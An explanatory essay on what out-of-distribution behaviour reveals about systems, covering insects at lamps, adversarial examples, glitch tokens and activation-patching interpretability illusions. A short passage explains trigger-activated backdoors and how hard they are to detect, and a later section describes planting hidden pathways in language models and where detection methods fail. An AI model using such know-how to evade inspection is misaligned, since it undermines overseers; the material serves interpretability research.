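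An observer can often predict the behaviour of a well-adapted system from its goal and surroundings while knowing very little about its insides. Someone who knows that Arctic animals hunt and hide by sight can guess that many are white without knowing how fur grows. But a correct prediction of this kind is weak evidence about the mechanism, because very different mechanisms can reach the same goal, as birds and aeroplanes do when they fly.

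Simon also claims that a system's inner structure shows when its surroundings demand more than it can do. In easy conditions, a motor's behaviour shows only what someone has set it to do. If the task requires the motor to reverse faster than it can, the delay shows something about its electrical and mechanical limits. Similarly, a bridge is normally just a smooth, level surface for vehicles, and people learn how strong its materials are only when they overload it.

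Simon also mentions two ways to build a device that counts to a thousand, and arithmetic shows where their readings would differ. One is a wheel with a notch at every third of a degree, which makes 1,080 notches. The other is a row of ten switches, which has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations of on and off. Up to 1,000, nobody could tell the two apart from their readings. At the 1,024th pulse, the switches return to zero while the wheel moves on to 1,024.

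A system can be under strain and still be within its operating range. A fully loaded bridge sags slightly, within limits its designers allowed, and an engineer can work out its stiffness from the sag. Strain reveals only some of a system's structure, the aspects Simon describes as "chiefly instrumental in limiting performance". If someone connects a heater to too high a voltage and the fuse blows, they learn about the fuse but not about how the heater makes heat.

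### Parts that training has used

Someone who can look inside a system has good reason to start with its normal range, because what the parts do there explains why the system has them. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Biologists call pumping its function because animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring in the conditions in which they lived. A severely chilled heart may quiver instead of beating, but that doesn't make quivering its function.

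A similar argument applies to models trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to reduce its error on the training examples. If some part of the model never affects the output on those examples, changing it doesn't change the error, so gradient descent can't improve it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, concludes that such a part cannot be intelligent. If a model does something skilful in new conditions, even something harmful, it must be using parts that were already active in training.

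The online discussion *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution* begins with a stronger version of this, the conjecture that an agent too far from its training data to pursue the goals its developers intended won't act intelligently either. One commenter rejects the conjecture, agreeing that any working machinery "must be doing its thing on the training distribution" and that in some sense it does the same thing elsewhere, but denying that it must therefore be aiming at the same goal. The agent that skilfully ran past the coin is an example. Another commenter explains that this could happen if the abstractions that keep a model's goals in order break down before the ones behind its skills.

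The training argument therefore helps an investigator decide where to look, but it doesn't predict what the model will do. An investigator can learn how the agent jumps over lava in a strange level by studying it in ordinary ones, but those levels won't show whether it is trying to reach the coin or the wall.

The argument also depends on having the right examples. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that somebody has planted in a model and that a particular input, called the trigger, sets off. The trigger might be an odd phrase. The commenter who rejected the conjecture sees very little hope of detecting arbitrary backdoors before seeing an example of the trigger. Whoever planted the backdoor may have trained the model on the trigger, but to an investigator without those examples, the machinery would appear to do nothing.

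Engineers can design systems with parts that everyday operation never uses. A car's airbag, for example, may do nothing in fifteen years of driving and reveal its function only in a crash. To find the function of every part, an investigator has to consider the whole operating range, including the emergencies the designers planned for.

### Insects around a lamp

A moth near a lamp is outside its operating range, and its behaviour there is a good clue to how it normally flies, though people took a long time to interpret it. They had proposed that insects mistake lamps for the moon and try to navigate by them, head for light as they would for a gap in foliage, are attracted by the heat, or are blinded by the glare. Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues (2024) tested these ideas in *Why flying insects gather at artificial light* by recording flight paths in three dimensions.

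Researchers in Costa Rica used a pair of high-speed cameras to record 477 videos of wild insects from ten orders. Near a lamp, insects circled it, climbed steeply away until they stalled, or turned upside down above it and dived. At least one of these manoeuvres appeared in 69 of the 83 videos of an upward-facing ultraviolet bulb, but in only three of the 41 videos without a light.

In the laboratory, the researchers glued tiny reflective markers to moths and dragonflies and tracked them with infrared cameras. The insects flew mostly at right angles to the direction of the lamp, with their backs tilted towards it, and seldom flew straight at it. On a scale from −1 (tilted directly away from the lamp) to 1 (directly towards it), the four main kinds of insect scored between 0.79 and 0.84. One of them, the common darter dragonfly, scored 0.17 with the light off.

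Fabian and colleagues explain this by the dorsal light response, a reflex that keeps an insect's back towards the brightest region it can see. Throughout the evolution of insect flight, that region has been the sky, even at night, so the reflex helps insects stay upright. Near a lamp, the reflex tilts them sideways. Since the force from an insect's wings tilts with its body, the insect turns towards the lamp and keeps circling.

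If this is right, light from above should not disrupt the insects' flight. The researchers shone an ultraviolet lamp onto a white sheet stretched over the flight path, and in 47 of 55 videos the insects showed none of the three manoeuvres. When they lit a sheet on the ground instead, insects turned over and crashed. The reflex was also enough to trap insects in a computer simulation. Across 300 short runs with randomly chosen settings, simulated insects with the reflex typically stayed near the lamp, while those without it flew off at a median of 1.85 metres per second.

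A separate test gave evidence against the moon theory, which predicts that an insect will keep the light on the same side of its body. Fabian and colleagues switched between two lamps while insects circled. In 25 of the 37 videos in which an insect moved to the new lamp, it circled in the opposite direction, which put the light on its other side.

The explanation has gaps. Oleander hawkmoths and vinegar flies flew over the lamps undisturbed in these tests, although lamps do trap oleander hawkmoths in the wild. It is also unclear why insects don't tilt towards the moon. The researchers didn't test how insects come to be near a lamp. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, only two of 50 moths released 85 metres from a light ended their flight at the light, so lamps may mainly trap insects passing nearby.

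Under an open sky, an insect that keeps its back to the brightest region flies just like one that senses gravity directly, so ordinary flight could not show which method insects use. Near a lamp, the two would fly differently. The circling seen around lamps was compatible with several theories, but the connection to normal flight favoured the theory that insects turn their backs to the light. Biologists already knew this reflex from tethered insects, and sky-like light made the strange behaviour largely disappear.

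### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

A classifier that correctly labels a photograph of a dog may call it a cat after a change too small for a person to notice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that many of these adversarial images exploit patterns the classifier also relies on for ordinary pictures. If so, those errors help show how the classifier normally works, whereas mere blind spots would reveal little about it.

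Their definitions start with two classes. Let y be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and let a feature f(x) be any number calculated from the picture x, scaled so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that for some positive ρ,

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over pictures. It is robust if it still tends to agree after the most damaging change δ that an attacker is allowed to make, so that for some positive γ,

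E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

For example, suppose a faint texture gives +1 or −1 and matches the label in 75% of pictures. The average of y · f(x), the label times the feature's value, is then 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If an invisible change to the picture can shift the feature by 1 in either direction, the average falls to −0.5 under attack, so the texture becomes misleading. If ear shape matches the label in 95% of pictures and an attacker can shift it by only 0.1, the average falls from 0.9 to 0.8. Ordinary training rewards accuracy on unaltered pictures, so it doesn't penalize a classifier for using the texture.

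To find out whether classifiers really use such fragile features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. They took a training picture, such as a dog, and picked a target class, such as "cat".
2. They altered the picture slightly until an existing classifier labelled it "cat".
3. They put it in the new training set with the label "cat".
4. They trained a new classifier on the whole set and tested it on ordinary pictures with the correct labels.

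If the alterations had only exploited quirks of the first classifier, the new one should have learned nothing useful about real cats. When the target classes were random, the new classifier correctly labelled 63.3% of the ordinary test pictures in a ten-class collection, where guessing gives 10%. A classifier trained on the original pictures and labels labelled 95.3% correctly.

A small amount of visible information can leak into the random version and help the new classifier, so the researchers also tried a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog a "cat". Everything a person can see in the training pictures then points to the wrong answer, and learning from it would lower the test score. The new classifier still got 43.7% right.

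The experiment is persuasive because it ends with a test on ordinary pictures. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that every adversarial image works this way. They cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial images that don't use such features and from which a new classifier cannot learn. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one trained model. An image that fools a classifier could therefore be of either kind, and it takes a test to find out which.

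Testing the same image on other classifiers can help show whether it exploits fragile features or a blind spot. Two networks trained on similar pictures will probably learn some of the same fragile features, but they are less likely to share a blind spot. Ilyas and colleagues compared five network designs and found that those that learned most from the relabelled pictures were also fooled most often by images made to fool the first network.

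*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the fragile features are, arguing that if they were as useful as natural ones, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. This standard is demanding, because a texture that helps only to tell these ten classes apart might fail it and still help a classifier label ordinary pictures correctly.

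### Tokens that training barely touched

Some strange outputs provide much less evidence about normal operation. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary, and learns useful values for it from text that contains the token. But *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) explains that developers usually build the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, separately and from a smaller collection of text. Some tokens therefore rarely or never occur in the model's training text.

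When a prompt contains one of these "glitch tokens", the model may produce garbled or invented text. *Fishing for Magikarp* calls them "under-trained" and uses "untrained" only for tokens that clearly never occurred in the training data. The model has had no chance to learn what an untrained token means, so its response is weak evidence about how it handles words. Given Christiano's argument, we would expect this of a part that training never used. The output does reveal a fault in how the system was built, namely that the tokenizer and the model learned from different text.

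Evidence from inside models fits this account. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) found that the embeddings of glitch tokens tend to cluster, and *GlitchProber* (2024) found that these tokens set off abnormal internal activity.

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) mentions reports that recent models, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, still have the problem. Its example is "fortawesome", a name associated with a library of icons. A model described a game about building forts when it received the name as a single glitch token, but described the icon library when a space split the name into "fort awesome".

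Tang and colleagues count a token as a glitch token if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. By this definition, 17.17% of the tokens in Llama 3.1 8B's vocabulary and 11.86% of those in Qwen3.8-27B's are glitch tokens. Those shares probably include many tokens that the model otherwise handles normally, since models can miscount the letters in familiar words such as "strawberry".

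The researchers then tried to repair glitch tokens without changing the model, by replacing each one with normal tokens that make up exactly the same text. Across ten models, this fixed 85.10% of glitch tokens on average, so most of the failures came from how the text was split into tokens, not from an inability to do the task. This result doesn't prove that the original tokens were under-trained, because shorter pieces could also make a well-known word easier to spell.

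A cruder repair shows why it is risky to judge a part only by its strange behaviour. Qwen's tokenizer builds long tokens by merging shorter ones, and it forms the glitch token "rastructure" as a step towards the normal token "Infrastructure". When Tang and colleagues deleted the merging rules that produce glitch tokens, they fixed 40.73% of Qwen's glitch tokens but broke 6.48% of its normal ones, and the total number of glitch tokens rose. Without the "rastructure" step, "Infrastructure" split into three pieces that the model couldn't handle properly.

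### From a strange output to an explanation

Ordinary behaviour is the best evidence of what a system and its parts are for, while behaviour under strain best shows what limits them. A strange output far outside the operating range may show neither, because it can come from mechanisms the system always uses or from something that normally plays no part. An investigator can use such an output to explain normal operation only if it suggests something about the system's ordinary behaviour that can be checked under ordinary conditions.

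Suppose the calculator in the oven shows 0 wherever it should show 8, but still shows 1 and 7 correctly. An engineer might guess that the display draws each digit from seven bars and that the middle one has gone out, since 0, 1 and 7 don't use it. The engineer can check this guess on a cool calculator, where 8 should differ from 0 only by the middle bar. If the hot display shows a different jumble every second instead, the engineer may have nothing to look for once the calculator has cooled down.

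## Experiments that put a neural network into states it never reaches by itself

The engineer with the faulty display could also open the calculator, disconnect the middle bar and see whether 8 turns into 0. Researchers do something similar to neural networks. Each part of a network produces a set of numbers, called its activation, for a given input. A researcher can replace one part's activation while the network runs, leave the rest alone and see how the output changes.

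In an example from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), a researcher runs a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activation of one part. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that part's activation with the saved one. If the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that part probably helps it recall where landmarks are.

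In Simon's examples, the strain on a system comes from outside. In these experiments, the input is ordinary but the experimenter changes the network internally, which can put it in a state that no input would produce. A state is natural if the network reaches it on some ordinary input without interference. In any other state, we may learn little from the output about how the network normally works.

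### What to put in place of an activation

There are four common replacements, and each makes a different assumption about natural states:

- Zero assumes that 0 is a neutral value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect this. If a part's activation always lies between 5 and 6, zero is extreme.
- Random noise assumes that the network treats scrambled numbers like missing information. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) warns that both noise and zeros can take a model far out of distribution.
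- The average over many inputs assumes that the average is itself an ordinary value. A unit that is always 0 or 1 never has an activation of 0.5.
- The value from another input is one that the part really takes, but using it assumes that it fits the current state of the rest of the network. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls this method probably the most principled.

Setting a unit's activation to its average can do more damage than setting it to zero. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that it did significantly more in the image networks it tested.

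Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing the output of one part of a network can do damage. It can delete information that later parts need, or it can "spoof" them by inserting misleading information. Only the damage from deletion measures how much the replaced part matters. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant value that does the least damage.

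The experiment used GPT-2 small, an early language model, and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". For the median part, replacing its output with the best constant did 11% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 33% as much as using its average, and 18% as much as using its value from a random other input. All four replacements remove everything the part conveyed about the current input, so the extra damage from the other three came from spoofing. The best constant may also be a value the part never produces by itself, since it is chosen only for its effect on the network's output.

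### A path that the network never uses

A network with two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, shows how even a value from a real input can mislead. On every input the two units are equal, either both 0 or both 1, and the output is

h₁ + 10 · max(0, h₁ − h₂ − 0.5)

| h₁ | h₂ | Output | Natural state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 6 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | No |

In both natural states the second term is zero, so the network outputs h₁. Suppose an experimenter takes an input for which both units are 0 and changes only h₁ to 1. The output rises to 6, of which 1 comes from the path the network uses and 5 from a path it never uses. Both units naturally take the values 0 and 1, but never in this combination. Changing both units to 1 gives the correct output, 1.

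The cruder replacements happen to be safer in this network, because setting h₁ to 0 or to 0.5 never activates the second term, whatever the value of h₂.

The result also depends on the direction of the change. If the experimenter starts from (1, 1) and changes h₁ to 0, the output falls by 1, not 6. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the difference between the effects in the two directions measures the interaction between a part and the rest of the network, here 1 − 6 = −5. In several language models, they ranked the attention heads, which move information between words, by importance in each direction. When the paired inputs differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two rankings almost agreed, with a correlation of 0.996 on one measure. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, the correlation was as low as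 0.15.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show that unnatural states are hard to avoid. Suppose the natural states of two units fill a disc of radius 1. The disc contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), but taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. Among convex shapes, only a box with its sides parallel to the axes contains every point made by combining coordinates in this way.

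They then tested three common methods on language models:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations of two groups of inputs.
- Sparse autoencoders replace an activation with a reconstruction built from separate features.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a direction in the activations along which swapping values changes the answer as a hypothesis predicts.

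For each method, they measured the earth mover's distance between the altered and natural states, which is roughly how far the altered states would have to move to match the natural ones. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural states.

Grant and colleagues call this departure from natural states "divergence" and consider it harmless to many claims when it doesn't affect later computation. For instance, if the next layer depends only on the sum h₁ + h₂, adding 3 to one unit and subtracting 3 from the other has no effect. They call divergence "pernicious" when it activates a hidden pathway, as in the toy network, or when it changes behaviour only in contexts the experimenter didn't test.

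An output of 6 at least looks odd, because the toy network never gives it naturally, but a hidden pathway can also produce an ordinary output. In an example from Grant and colleagues, a small network scores class A inputs 0.25 or 0.5 and class B inputs 0. Mean-difference patching changes the two class B scores to 0.5 and 0.25, as if the inputs were class A, but the 0.5 comes entirely from a unit that is inactive on every natural input.

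Someone who only wants to control the output may not care which path produces it, but the result is poor evidence that the network normally uses that path to recognise class A.

To keep altered states closer to natural ones, the researchers add a penalty to the training of DAS:

L = ½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*)

Here ĥ is the altered state, and h* is the average of natural states that have the properties the swap should produce. The cosine is 1 when ĥ and h* point in the same direction. When the toy network's intended output is 1, h* is (1, 1). Changing only h₁ gives a penalty of about 0.15, while changing both units gives a penalty of −0.5, the lowest possible value.

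In a language model with seven billion parameters, a small weight on this penalty reduced divergence without reducing accuracy. On an artificial task with ten classes, a modified version of the penalty used alone gave an earth mover's distance of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS, and both were over 99% accurate. In a related test, the directions it found also worked better on classes left out of training.

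The penalty reduces divergence whether it is harmless or pernicious. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden pathway may be active even when the distance is smaller, and they leave open how to tell the two kinds of divergence apart in general.

### Was it an illusion?

Researchers had already argued about one such case, a network that Makelov and colleagues constructed to copy its input x. Its three hidden units, h₁, h₂ and h₃, have the values x, 0 and x, and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first unit has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it were not always 0, and the third passes x to the output.

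Suppose the input is 1 and an experimenter wants the network to behave as if the input were 5. Swapping the value of h₃ gives the state (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Swapping along a direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally gives the state (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This happens because the swap uses the difference in h₁, which normally doesn't affect the output, to change h₂ from 0 to 2. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the experiment seems to show that h₁ and h₂ do the copying when they don't.

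Both altered states are unnatural, since h₁ and h₃ are always equal on real inputs. The distance to the nearest natural state is about 2.4 for (3, 2, 1) and about 2.8 for (1, 0, 5), so distance can't be used to identify the misleading one either.

A similar effect occurs in GPT-2 small. Distributed alignment search (DAS) found a direction in one layer's activations. Swapping activations along that direction between prompts reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. When the part of the direction that can't affect the output was removed, the reduction was only 13.5%. Replacing the whole layer's activation slightly strengthened the preference. Earlier work had also found that this layer contributed little to the task.

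Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, made three main objections:

- The test for an illusion also rejects sound explanations. In the copying network, removing the ineffective component from the h₃ direction reduces the output from 5 to 1.8, although h₃ really does the copying.
- The swap in GPT-2 changed only 4.2% of the answers, which they read as a failure to find any relevant structure.
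- A second experiment, on recalling facts, trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so the directions might not work for any others.

The objection about the test is correct, so a large ineffective component isn't enough to prove an illusion. The 4.2% is less decisive. Makelov and colleagues argue that several parts often contribute to one signal, so a part that shifts the preference by nearly half is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone. They also found such directions after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, which strongly suggests that finding one is little evidence of what the layer has learned.

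The dispute is partly about how to divide a network into components. Makelov and colleagues concede that, in the copying network, a different choice of axes would make the misleading direction look like the sound one. For real models, they rely on evidence that whole layers and attention heads do distinct jobs. Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and would treat well-supported examples as discoveries about the network's structure. Their view is reasonable for claims about what the network could do, but less so for claims about what it does on ordinary inputs.

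### Planting hidden pathways

Researchers can measure how well anyone detects pernicious divergence only if they know which experiments succeeded through the wrong path. Liu and Chen solved this problem in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (September 2026) by planting hidden pathways in four language models, the largest with about seven billion parameters.

Each planted unit activates only when a certain signal exceeds the highest level it reached on any test prompt, so the pathways are inactive on ordinary runs of those prompts and the model's answers stay the same. The researchers then altered activations and ran each experiment with the pathways on and off. If an experiment produced the intended answer only with the pathways on, it had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. They ran about 1.4 million such experiments, mostly on choosing between "is" and "are" or between "he" and "she".

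Their detection method looks at what happens after the altered activation. It records the range of each later neuron on natural runs that gave the same answer, then repeats the experiment with every neuron held within its range. The score is

max(0, lost preference) / typical natural preference

where the lost preference is how much the model's preference for its answer falls when the neurons are held in range. If the toy network computed max(0, h₁ − h₂ − 0.5) in a later neuron, that neuron would always be 0 on natural runs. Holding it at 0 would reduce the output from 6 to 1 and expose the hidden path.

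Liu and Chen compared this method with distance scores like those some monitors use. The table shows the range of AUROCs (0.5 is chance) across models and tasks, counting only experiments that produced the intended answer.

| Method | Some neurons leave their natural range | Every neuron stays in range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from nearby natural states | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Holding later neurons in range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
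| Moving later activity towards nearby natural states, then holding it in range | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance often did worse than chance. Liu and Chen suggest this is because a small push can activate a planted pathway, while a genuine change of answer often needs a larger one. The new method worked well when a pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. It was unreliable when each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural, although first moving the activity towards natural states often helped.

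The experiments also showed that DAS tends to find hidden pathways when they are available. On the "he" or "she" task, with pathways that pushed neurons out of range, 81–100% of its successes depended mainly on the planted pathways. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers cut this share from nearly 100% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. Even with the penalty, barring DAS from the directions that carried most of the genuine signal made it succeed less often, and at least 92% of its remaining successes on this task still depended mainly on the planted pathways that pushed neurons out of range.

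In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successes with standard methods depended heavily on neurons outside their natural range. This supports Wu and colleagues' view that the problem rarely matters, at least for these models and tasks. One exception was a restricted version of DAS in Qwen2.5-7B, which depended on such neurons in 49 of its 154 successes on the "is" or "are" task. Liu and Chen treat these cases only as candidates, since nobody knows the true mechanism.

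The low rate is also weaker evidence than it looks. The same check detected 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes when planted pathways pushed neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed in range. The check doesn't cover pathways through attention heads, and later parts of a network may compensate when the researchers hold neurons in range. Results for individual set-ups can also be unstable. Repeating one GPT-2 experiment on a different graphics processor changed the method's AUROC from 0.86 to 0.76.

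### Reading a study of this kind

A reader can first check whether the researchers compared altered states with natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its altered activations were 0.91 to 1.10 times as large as the originals, while natural activations differed from one another by factors of 0.90 to 1.11. The study also altered a neighbouring position by a similar amount and found a very different effect on the model's stated confidence. This control is more useful than the size comparison, because general disruption would probably have had similar effects at both positions. But Liu and Chen's results show that an altered state can be close to natural ones and still activate a hidden pathway.

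The replacement values should come from real inputs where possible, preferably inputs that differ only in the property under study. If two parts always vary together, researchers should try changing them together, as with h₁ and h₂. Making the change in both directions and in several contexts also helps. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), the same change made a model more likely to answer "yes" when the question was asked on its own, but more likely to answer "no" after a conversation about chakras.

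Most importantly, the claimed mechanism should also be visible in runs without intervention. In the copying network, h₂ is 0 on every such run, so it can't be carrying the input to the output. Makelov and colleagues did this kind of check on another direction in GPT-2, which they concluded the model does use. The direction responded to the order of the names in ordinary runs, and they traced which parts of the model wrote to it and which read from it. Observing ordinary runs can't replace the experiment, though, because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a neuron's activity can closely track a concept and still have little or no effect on the answer.
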